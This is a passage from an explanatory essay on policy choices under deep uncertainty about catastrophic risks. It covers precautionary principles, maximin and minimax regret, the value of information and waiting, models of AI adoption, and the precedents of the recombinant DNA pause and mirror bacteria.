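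Nordhaus suggests a way to check whether a cut-off is harmless. Suppose a building code considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and so forbids building within 100 metres of a fault. Regulators can lower the cut-off to 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on, recalculating the distance each time. If the distance hardly changes, they can safely ignore the rarer earthquakes. If it grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the cut-off is determining the result. For this reason, Weitzman regarded the cut-offs in most economic models of climate change as arbitrary. In the $1 trillion example, the break-even probability falls from 4% to 2% to 1.3% as the analyst includes rarer disasters, so her choice of cut-off would largely determine whether to buy the measure.

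## Choosing without a probability anyone trusts

The $20 billion measure is worth buying only if the chance of the $1 trillion loss within ten years is above 4%. An official's advisers may give estimates both above and below 4%, and she may have no good reason to trust one adviser over another. She still has to decide, and philosophers, lawyers and economists have proposed several rules for choosing without a probability.

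A regulator may not need a probability to make a decision. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, separates pure uncertainty, where nobody can assign any probability, from bounded uncertainty, where people can at least give a range. A range is often enough for the break-even test. For example, a regulator should adopt a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million if its benefits are sure to be at least $150 million. Sunstein thinks regulators rarely face pure uncertainty, but some ranges are too wide to help. If a new technology's harms could be anything from zero to human extinction, and its benefits anything from zero to $2 trillion, the break-even test can't determine whether to allow it.

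### Weak and strong precaution

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. They agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also quotes a stronger version, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. This version covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

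Under the Rio wording, a lack of proof doesn't stop the official from buying the $20 billion measure. The Wingspread wording would require a company whose technology created the threat to show that the technology was safe.

Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* also sets out four intermediate versions of the principle, which the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished. Under the mildest, uncertainty doesn't rule out regulation. The second limits an activity to some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The third requires the best available technology, and the fourth and strictest bans the activity. The last two apply when an activity might cause substantial harm and its supporters can't show that the risk is negligible.

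Sunstein considers the weak version of the precautionary principle a truism, though a useful one. He cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. The harder task is to match the response to the evidence. He suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only research, stronger evidence a public warning, and even stronger evidence legal controls.

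### Why the strong version forbids every option

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. He takes it to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. But regulation creates risks too. Slow approval of medicines protects some patients from badly tested drugs and deprives others of drugs that would have saved them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

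One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost more than $200 million a year and might save more than 100 lives a year, or as few as six. Expensive regulation may also cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates range from one death per $7 million spent to one per $50 million, so the new limit could cause between four and nearly 30 deaths a year. On balance, it might prevent almost 100 deaths a year or cause more than 20. The Environmental Protection Agency also feared that higher bills would drive people to private wells, which contain more arsenic. A regulator who had to prove her decision safe could neither adopt the limit nor reject it.

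Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these estimates. His argument requires only that they might be right, because a possible risk is enough to trigger the strong principle.

The argument works best against a principle that applies to every action, including regulation. Supporters of the Wingspread statement could answer that it puts the burden of proof on people who propose an activity, and that a regulation isn't an activity. Their rule would then give a clear instruction, but only because it ignored deaths caused by regulation. An official's caution doesn't reduce the harm to a patient who dies for lack of a medicine.

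Some defenders of the precautionary principle reply that officials need pressure to act, because people are often too optimistic about remote dangers and governments neglect harms that will not appear for years. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, describes the legal scholar David Dana's argument that the principle corrects for defects in how people think about probability, partly by leading them to produce more information. A company can often study its own technology more easily than the public can, which is a reason to make the company do the research. Sunstein accepts that a narrow form of the principle can do some good in this way, but he points out that officials may also neglect the people whom precaution would hurt, such as those who would eat better if farmers could grow genetically modified crops.

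Another reply, which Waldron made in the London Review of Books, is that Sunstein gives too little attention to who bears the harm. An analyst who values protection by what people would pay for it undervalues protection for the poor. A poor man won't pay $100,000 to avoid a 10% chance of dying from cancer, because he doesn't have $100,000, and the analyst then concludes that his life is worth less than $1 million. Sunstein does count the harm to poor countries among the strongest reasons for acting on climate change. But precaution can also harm the poor most. A ban on the insecticide DDT may be right for rich countries and still deprive poor ones of a cheap and effective tool.

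### The European Commission's guidelines

In January 2000 the EEB, a federation of environmental groups, urged the European Commission not to limit precaution for financial reasons, according to Agence Europe's *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle"* (2000). Eight days later, the Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) called for precautionary measures to be proportionate and for their costs to be examined.

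Under these guidelines, officials may invoke the principle only after they have identified a possible danger and scientists have evaluated it as fully as they can but cannot settle how large the risk is. Any measure must be proportional to the level of protection the authorities have chosen, treat comparable situations alike and be consistent with earlier measures. Officials must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science improves. The Commission accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but said it is not always proportional. Officials can also fund research, issue a recommendation or do nothing.

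This differs somewhat from the economist's idea of proportion. Suppose a government had decided to tolerate at most a 0.5% chance of the $1 trillion loss. A measure that halved a 1% chance would meet that limit exactly, and a ban on the technology might go further than necessary. The $20 billion price would matter only in the separate examination of costs and benefits. That examination also covers public acceptability and gives the protection of health priority over economic considerations. Sunstein finds the guidelines generally sensible but objects to that priority. He argues that a very slight improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense, and that large expenses can themselves damage health.

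The European Commission declined to make developers prove safety in every case. According to *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's official summary, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. For other products, authorities may move the burden of proof to the producer or importer, but only case by case.

Officials also do not need a numerical probability. In a dispute over growth hormones, the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled that a risk assessment need not be quantitative. WTO rules on food safety and animal and plant health also allow provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient, as long as governments seek better evidence. The European Commission interpreted "provisional" as lasting until scientific knowledge improves, with no fixed time limit.

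The Commission left politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable, so two governments could follow its guidelines and reach opposite decisions about the same technology.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Sunstein later defended a narrower principle of his own in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), arguing that precautions against the worst case make sense when the outcome could be catastrophic. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits much later. And probabilities may be missing altogether, in which case expected loss can't guide the decision.

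An official who has no probability for a threat can use two rules from decision theory. Under maximin, the official chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and under minimax regret, the one whose largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. To apply them to the $1 trillion threat, the official can consider two cases, one where the event is certain without the measure and one where it is impossible. If it is certain, buying the measure costs $20 billion and leaves a 50% chance of losing $1 trillion, for an expected total cost of $520 billion.

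| | Cost if the event would happen | Cost if it would not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1,000 billion | $0 | $480 billion |
| Buy the measure | $520 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |

Both rules recommend buying the measure. The worst possible loss is $520 billion with it and $1,000 billion without it, and the official's maximum regret is $20 billion for buying it and $480 billion for doing nothing. But if the probability is 1%, the expected cost is $25 billion with the measure and $10 billion without it, so the expected-loss test rejects it.

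The rules would also recommend the measure at much higher prices. Maximin compares only the costs in the first column, so it favours the measure at any price up to $500 billion. Under minimax regret, an official who buys the measure unnecessarily regrets its whole price. If she goes without it but turns out to need it, she regrets $500 billion minus the price. These regrets are equal at $250 billion, so minimax regret favours the measure only up to that price.

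Neither rule uses a probability, but each leads to the same spending here as assuming a particular one. Under maximin, an official spends as if the event were certain, and so as much as under Cheney's one per cent doctrine. Under minimax regret, the official spends as if the chance were 50%, but someone who rejects a figure of 1% because the evidence is poor has no better evidence for 50%. In any choice between two options with two possible states of the world, minimax regret gives the same answer as the principle of insufficient reason, which treats unknown probabilities as equal. Sunstein calls that principle essentially arbitrary, since ignorance gives no reason to think the probabilities are equal.

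She could narrow the range of probabilities. If she were confident that the chance was at most 12%, maximin would justify spending up to $60 billion and minimax regret up to $30 billion. With a ceiling of 3%, the limits would be $15 billion and $7.5 billion, so neither rule would justify the $20 billion measure. The dispute would then be about the highest probability that anyone should take seriously.

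The answers also depend on how the official describes the outcomes. The $520 billion is an average. Because the measure only halves the chance of disaster, the worst outcome after she buys it is the full $1 trillion loss plus the $20 billion spent. If she applied maximin to final outcomes, she would refuse the measure, along with every other costly precaution that makes a disaster less likely without ruling it out or reducing its damage. Under minimax regret, by contrast, the most she would pay rises from $250 billion to $500 billion if she separates the cases in which the measure would have prevented the disaster from those in which it would have failed.

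Adding an option that nobody would choose can change what minimax regret recommends. Suppose the measure costs $240 billion. The largest regret is then $240 billion from buying it and $260 billion from doing nothing, so the rule recommends buying. Now someone proposes expanding the dangerous technology at once, which would gain $100 billion if the event did not happen and lose $1,500 billion if it did. The rule does not select this proposal, but missing the $100 billion gain raises the largest regret from buying to $340 billion. The largest regret from doing nothing stays at $260 billion, so the rule now recommends doing nothing.

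### When philosophers defend maximin

Few philosophers would apply maximin to everything. John Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice, called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Sunstein sets out the three conditions under which Rawls thought it plausible:

- People cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of them.
- They care very little about anything they might gain beyond what maximin guarantees them.
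- The other options could lead to outcomes that they can hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions in 2006. He imagines a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A person with no idea of the odds would be foolhardy to risk the bullet for another $50. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, which rules out made-up dangers.

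The $1 trillion threat only partly meets Rawls's conditions. Spending $20 billion would cost each American about $60, which the country would hardly miss, but the $500 billion that maximin would allow would cost each about $1,500. A $1 trillion loss would also be terrible but not unacceptable in Rawls's sense, since a large economy could recover from it. Human extinction fits this third condition much better. But if the only way to rule out extinction caused by AI were to stop developing AI, people would have to give up what Sunstein calls extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and the second condition, that people care little about the gains they forgo, would not be met.

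Sunstein suspects the three conditions for using maximin make the rule trivial. Anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe, but real precautions rarely cost so little. Gardiner thought climate change met all three conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein replies that following maximin would make energy far more expensive and probably increase poverty and unemployment, so governments cannot claim to care little about the cost.

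Economists also object that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. It would be strange, for example, to turn down an option that almost certainly brings great wealth because of a 0.0001% chance of disaster. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes people know the odds, and under pure uncertainty they do not. He concedes that the objection has some force when uncertainty is bounded. If regulators know that the chance of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule might still require them to eliminate the risk.

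Sunstein proposes a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. Officials would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring anything from a net gain of $2 billion a year to a net loss of $10 million. Under maximin, officials would ban it, even though the country could easily absorb the loss and the ban might forfeit a very large gain. Sunstein would let them favour the option with the better best case when the downsides are about equal.

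Like the one per cent doctrine, maximin also has trouble ranking threats. Sunstein points out that a society that spent heavily on even one possible catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for less severe but still terrible hazards with a 90% chance of occurring.

Sunstein still thinks strong protection is reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That attitude is hard to reconcile with his argument that excessive precaution against arsenic could itself kill people. It is also easier to accept for the $20 billion measure than for a programme costing $500 billion.

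### Weighing the best case against the worst

Maximin considers only the worst case. The legal scholar Daniel Farber prefers a rule that also gives weight to the best case. The decision-maker identifies the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, then decides how optimistic or pessimistic to be in balancing them. She expresses this as a number α between 0 and 1, which is the weight she gives to the worst outcome, and the best outcome gets the rest. When α is 1, the rule is the same as maximin.

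For the $1 trillion threat, the weighted cost of doing nothing is $1,000 billion × α. The weighted cost of buying the measure is

$520 billion × α + $20 billion × (1 − α)

Buying is cheaper if α is above 4%, which is also the break-even probability. When the official treats the event as either certain or impossible, choosing α amounts to choosing a probability.

The rule is more useful with a narrower range. Suppose the official thinks the chance of disaster lies between 0.25% and 12%, a range that covers the middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. Her best and worst cases are then the expected costs at each end of the range. She should buy the measure if she gives the pessimistic end a weight of at least 32%.

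Farber argues that politicians and the public can understand his three questions, whereas experts can hide value judgements inside technical models. His method suggests strong precautions against climate change and weaker ones against nanotechnology. The value of α doesn't show how large the danger is. If an official reports the α at which her decision would change, others can see how cautious they would have to be to agree with her.

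### Testing a plan in many futures

Another approach starts with the plan and looks for the conditions that would make it fail. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed this method, called robust decision-making. Analysts run a proposed plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of assumptions each time. They look for the conditions that most of the bad results share. Then they revise the plan to cope better with those conditions and run the simulations again. They prefer a plan that does acceptably well in most of the futures, even if another plan would do better in the future that seems most likely.

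RAND researchers used the method to examine a long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water in a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. Nobody could give reliable probabilities for how climate change would affect the local supply. The researchers simulated the plan under different combinations of assumptions about the climate, demand and costs. It did badly mainly in futures that combined a much drier region, less imported water because of climate change, and less rain soaking into the ground to refill the aquifers. The researchers then tested changes, such as using water more efficiently and storing more of it underground, as well as versions in which managers would check supplies periodically and invest more if shortages seemed likely. The versions with periodic checks failed in fewer futures. The agency could use this result without first agreeing on how likely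 a dry future was.

A small version of the method can be worked by hand for the $1 trillion threat. Suppose the chance of disaster could be 0.2%, 1%, 5% or 10%, and the $20 billion measure could remove 10%, 50% or 90% of the risk, which makes 12 possible futures. A smaller measure costs $2 billion and always removes half as much risk as the large one. The table gives the net benefit of the large measure, then the small one, in billions of dollars.

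| Chance of disaster | Large programme removes 10% | Removes 50% | Removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −19.8 / −1.9 | −19.0 / −1.5 | −18.2 / −1.1 |
| 1% | −19.0 / −1.5 | −15.0 / +0.5 | −11.0 / +2.5 |
| 5% | −15.0 / +0.5 | +5.0 / +10.5 | +25.0 / +20.5 |
| 10% | −10.0 / +3.0 | +30.0 / +23.0 | +70.0 / +43.0 |

The small programme pays for itself in eight of the 12 futures and never loses as much as $2 billion, while the large one pays for itself in only four. But in the bottom right-hand corner, where the danger is high and protection works well, the small programme brings $27 billion less than the large one. An official who wanted to minimise her largest regret would choose the large programme, which never falls more than $19.8 billion short of the best choice. "Robust" therefore needs a definition, because different definitions can favour different plans.

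The count of eight out of 12 is not a probability of success either, because adding more futures with a 0.2% chance of disaster would make both programmes look worse without changing anything in the world. The table is more useful for revising the plan. The small programme's main weakness is in futures where the risk is high and protection can greatly reduce it, so the official might start with that programme and prepare to expand it if evidence of such a future appeared. She would also need to judge whether she could safely wait for that evidence.

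### Resilience as a policy for AI

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose AI policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible. They favour resilience, which is society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them. Governments can strengthen it by securing computer networks, requiring companies to report incidents and protecting employees who reveal dangers. Better network security would protect hospitals and power companies from ordinary criminals even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. Narayanan and Kapoor are much more sceptical of restricting who may build or release powerful models. They argue that this could concentrate the technology in a few companies, so that a failure at one would do more damage.

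This approach lets people who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and people who put it at 20% support the same measures without first settling their disagreement about the odds.

The test has a weakness when applied strictly, because a policy that must be worthwhile even if the extreme risk is negligible has to pass a cost-benefit test with the probability of catastrophe set at zero. This is the opposite extreme from maximin. A $2 billion measure that halved a 1% chance of the $1 trillion loss would be worthwhile, but it would fail the test unless it also brought at least $2 billion of everyday benefits. If the chance were 10%, the $20 billion measure would be worth $30 billion more than its cost, but an official who bought only resilience measures might never consider it.

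Resilience also assumes that society can recover. Better backups and emergency services can limit the damage from a cyberattack, but they may do little about a permanent loss of control over AI. Someone who takes that danger seriously will want measures to prevent it, including some that would be wasteful if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that restrictions carry their own dangers, so a government that avoids them may be giving up less than it appears from the numbers. That reply is strongest against broad restrictions on open models and weaker against a preventive measure that is expensive but otherwise harmless, such as extra safety testing inside a few large companies. Governments can justify resilience measures without agreeing on the chance of catastrophe, but to conclude that those measures are enough, they must assume that the chance is low or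 that stronger measures would not work.

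## Acting now or waiting for evidence

An official who trusts none of the available estimates can sometimes pay for a better one. The value of information is how much, on average, learning more would improve a decision. A study can be worth billions of dollars even when the protective measure it examines isn't worth buying.

### What a study is worth

If the $1 trillion threat has a 1% chance of striking within ten years, the $20 billion measure isn't worth buying, and the official accepts an expected loss of $10 billion. Now suppose a study could reveal, in time to act, whether the event will happen without the measure. There is a 99% chance that it won't, in which case she spends nothing. If it will, she buys the measure, and her expected total cost is the $520 billion calculated earlier. A 1% chance of that cost comes to $5.2 billion. The study lowers her expected loss by $4.8 billion,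 so she should pay up to that much for it.

No real study is that reliable. In the table, accuracy means the chance that the study gives the right answer, whether or not the event is coming.

| Accuracy of the study | Chance of the event after an alarm | Most the study is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $4.8 billion |
| 99% | 50% | $4.6 billion |
| 95% | 16% | $3.6 billion |
| 90% | 8.3% | $2.3 billion |
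| 80% | 3.9% | $0 |

False alarms cause most of the decline, because the threat is rare. Out of 1,000 such threats, ten would be real, and a study with 90% accuracy would detect nine of them. It would also give a false alarm for 99 of the 990 harmless ones. An alarm would still raise the probability above the 4% break-even point, so the official would act on it. With 80% accuracy, an alarm would leave the probability just below 4%. She would refuse the measure whatever the study found, so she would have no reason to pay for the study.

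The threat may also strike before the study is finished. If it is equally likely to strike at any time in the ten years and a perfect study takes five years, half the danger comes before the results, and the study is worth $2.4 billion. If the study takes nine years, it is worth $480 million.

Waiting costs more when the danger is greater. At a 10% chance, buying the measure at once has an expected total cost of $70 billion, against $100 billion for doing nothing. If the official waits five years, unprotected, for a perfect study, the expected total is $76 billion. Waiting is better than buying at once only if the study takes less than about three years and nine months.

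If the measure costs $2 billion a year and she can cancel it at any time, she can also start now and stop if the five-year study finds no danger. That lowers the expected total to $60.5 billion, which is less than the total for either buying the whole measure or waiting.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

The saving in that last case comes from being able to stop. Economists use the term *option value* for the value of keeping a choice open. The idea goes back to 1974, when Arrow and Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and the French economist Claude Henry published a similar result.

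The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Suppose, with invented figures, that the land is sure to be worth $100 million as farmland. As forest, it is worth $180 million if biologists find valuable species there and nothing if they don't, with even odds. The forest's average value is $90 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours clearing it. But if the government waits for the biologists' findings, it can keep the forest if it is valuable and clear it if it isn't, which is worth $140 million on average. Even if the delay costs $10 million in lost crops, waiting is worth $30 million more than clearing at once.

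Option value arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the step is hard to undo and people will learn more later. If nobody will ever find out what the forest contains, the government gains nothing by waiting. Option value can also be small in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary factors, such as what the forests were worth to other countries.

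Precautions can cause irreversible losses, even though people usually cite irreversibility as a reason to take them. With climate change, nobody can quickly undo the warming or recover money already spent on specialised equipment to prevent it. Restrictions on technology can also cause permanent losses. A government can repeal a ban on a line of research, but by then the researchers may have moved to other fields, and patients who needed the resulting medicine may have died. An official deciding whether to act or wait therefore has to compare the permanent losses on each side and how likely they are.

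### When the prospect of learning justifies more caution

Many people assume that society should be more careful while it waits for science to improve. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) worked out when this is true. They imagine two societies that use a product which may turn out to be toxic, where the harm depends on the total amount used over time. Both have the same beliefs about the danger today, but in one of them scientists will learn more before people decide how much to use in future. The question is whether that society should use less now than the other.

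The prospect of better information affects caution today in two opposing ways. People will be able to adjust later, so they will be better off on average and have less reason to worry now. But their future also becomes more variable, because they will use a lot of the product if scientists clear it and very little if they don't, and prudent people prepare for that by holding back now.

Gollier and colleagues found that caution wins only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Both quantities have exact definitions. If *v* is the utility function, risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″. With the marginal utility from the discussion of the dismal theorem, 1/C^α, risk aversion is α/C and prudence is (α + 1)/C. The condition becomes

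α + 1 > 2α, or α < 1

When α is in the usual range of 2 to 5, the prospect of better science is a reason to take *less* care now, but when α is exactly 1, it makes no difference. Gollier and colleagues suggest this may be why learning hardly mattered in several well-known climate models, which used that value.

If people cannot remove the substance once it has accumulated, this irreversibility always favours using less today. The prospect of better information also favours using less if α is below 1. In a numerical example with α at 0.5, that prospect cuts present use from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 if the accumulation is irreversible. If α is above 1, the prospect of better information favours using more today, and either effect can be larger. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich concluded that the advice to preserve more flexibility under greater uncertainty has "a weak economic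 basis".

### A model of slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman reached a much more cautious conclusion about AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have very harmful uses that nobody has discovered. If it does, a disaster will reveal them at an unknown date, and some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to go back.

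Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In their example, the initial chance is 20%. They chose this figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses. If a disaster is coming, the average wait is 20 years, so two quiet decades would lower the chance from 20% to about 8%. A sector should switch once

extra output this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to go back × cost of being stuck

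The cost of being stuck with the new technology includes the damage in every later year and the output that the old technology would have produced. Suppose the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and that the damage in one sector would be twice its output. After ten years, switching would add about 6% to the sector's output, but a gain of 41% would be needed to justify it, so the sector should wait. After 30 years, the gain would be 20% and the gain needed would be 18%, so it should switch. On these assumptions, no sector would switch for about 18 years, and the most dangerous ones would take about 40.

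If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the safest sectors switch to it after about nine years, but the most dangerous wait almost 60. A better technology can therefore justify a slower introduction, partly because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Also, when its benefits grow almost as fast as economists discount the future (4% a year here), most of their value comes much later, so a short delay loses little of it.

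Private firms would adopt the technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer safety record. Regulators would need to know which sectors those are. Carpenter and colleagues ask how anyone could estimate the damage before a disaster happens, which is partly why they want underwriters to price hypothetical disasters.

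If the damage is small compared with the benefits, the conclusion reverses, and faster improvement becomes a reason for faster adoption. The same can be true if regulators can prevent misuse. The model also assumes that a disaster is no more likely in a year with powerful systems than in a year with weak ones. If that is wrong, a decade without a disaster with today's systems is poor evidence about much stronger ones, and society learns less by waiting than the model implies.

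### Learning by using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence also arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) had noted the same assumption in Arrow and Fisher's work. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology.

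Suppose a technology brings $1 billion of benefits in each of two periods, but if it is harmful it also does $5 billion of damage in each. Ignoring discounting, the technology is worth adopting if the chance of harm is below 20%. Now suppose that using it widely in the first period will show whether it is harmful, and that people can then withdraw it. At a 30% chance of harm, the first period brings an average loss of $0.5 billion. But there is a 70% chance that the technology proves safe and brings $1 billion in the second period, an average gain of $0.7 billion, so the trial is worthwhile. The same is true for any chance of harm below one in three.

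The effect of learning depends on how people learn and on whether they can withdraw the technology. In the table, an optimist is someone who would adopt the technology on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn | Technology can be withdrawn | Technology cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may try a little |
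| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for drugs and buildings, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A test might show that a social media algorithm is harmless to individual users and still miss its effect on a whole society. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them. Small experiments work for harms that show up on a small scale, but they would be a bad way to find out whether people can control a system that might escape permanently.

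### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists have twice held back from experiments because of dangers that nobody had observed. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, mostly *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine DNA from *E. coli* and its viruses with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, but he postponed the work after other scientists objected.

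In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The group admitted that the danger was potential and that there was little data on it.

Scientists gave up fairly little, because the pause covered a small part of molecular biology and most of it lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits.

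In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines similar to the Asilomar rules, and it began to relax them within a few years. By then researchers had tested some of the fears directly. In one series of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice in a high-security laboratory, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The Asilomar rules allowed scientists to collect the evidence that later justified relaxing them.

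Working out how to do the experiments safely was worth a few months' delay, even though the danger turned out to be small. The pause would have been much harder to justify if it had covered all of molecular biology or had continued until someone proved the work harmless.

### The warning against mirror bacteria

The second case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

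In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, and published a 299-page technical report with their evidence. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had once seen creating mirror organisms as a long-term goal, but changed their minds while analysing the danger. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

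Nobody can observe a mirror bacterium, so the evidence comes from experiments on mirror molecules and from general biology, and it leaves room for doubt. Such a bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that one immunologist, Dr Perrin, criticised the warning for its limited discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs that might work. KZ24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British science advisers thought a reversed structure might hide a bacterium from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting cells. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which some of the scientists use to organise the debate, has since taken the question to immunologists. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) lists a discussion at the immunologists' own meeting among those the fund supported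 that year.

Scientists have so far given up little by not making mirror bacteria. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post from the day of the warning, describes the work as a minor part of biology with little funding. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning do not think anyone is currently trying to make mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have ruled out paying for it. Mirror molecules, which can make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, remain acceptable. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, writes that scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years, so nobody is giving up a near-term benefit.

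A ban on finished mirror organisms affects almost nobody, but limits on the tools that lead to them could affect people who design drugs. BBC Science Focus reports that at the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that other kinds of research might inadvertently make mirror life easier to create. Participants at a US National Academies workshop discussed how to govern the milestones on the way to mirror life. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, followed by government action.

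It is also much less clear how anyone could lift the restriction. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies*, some scientists want a moratorium until researchers can demonstrate safety. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but the decisive test would be to create the bacterium, which the scientists behind the warning oppose even in the most secure laboratory. A 2026 RAND report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warns that there are few reliable early signs and that containment may become impossible with the first successful experiment. After Asilomar, scientists could learn by doing the work carefully, but a moratorium on mirror bacteria could last indefinitely unless partial evidence is enough to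 lift it.

Even a permanent ban may be proportionate if the field is small and its benefits are distant, but it would be harder to justify for a technology that millions of people already use.

### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and around 100 other experts first published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems can gain new abilities quickly and unexpectedly, so governments often have to decide whether to act before they have much scientific evidence. Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm.

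A pause does not resolve this dilemma by itself. Like a study, it is worthwhile only if people use the time to learn or build something that changes what they do next. In 2023 an open letter called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. It also asked developers and independent experts to use that time to write shared safety rules. The biologists who stopped work in 1974 had a narrower task, and could agree on rules for particular experiments.

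A government can also prepare now and decide in advance what evidence would make it go further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares this to military planning, where officials prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. It recommends concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Some AI developers have made similar if-then commitments, promising to take a specific protective step if a specific warning sign appears.

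Triggers work only if the warning comes early enough. If a safeguard takes two years to build and the danger arrives one year after the trigger, officials should start building before the trigger. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters expect artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, within one to four years. They write that annual assessments would be too slow on that timescale. Competition between companies and countries makes waiting even harder.

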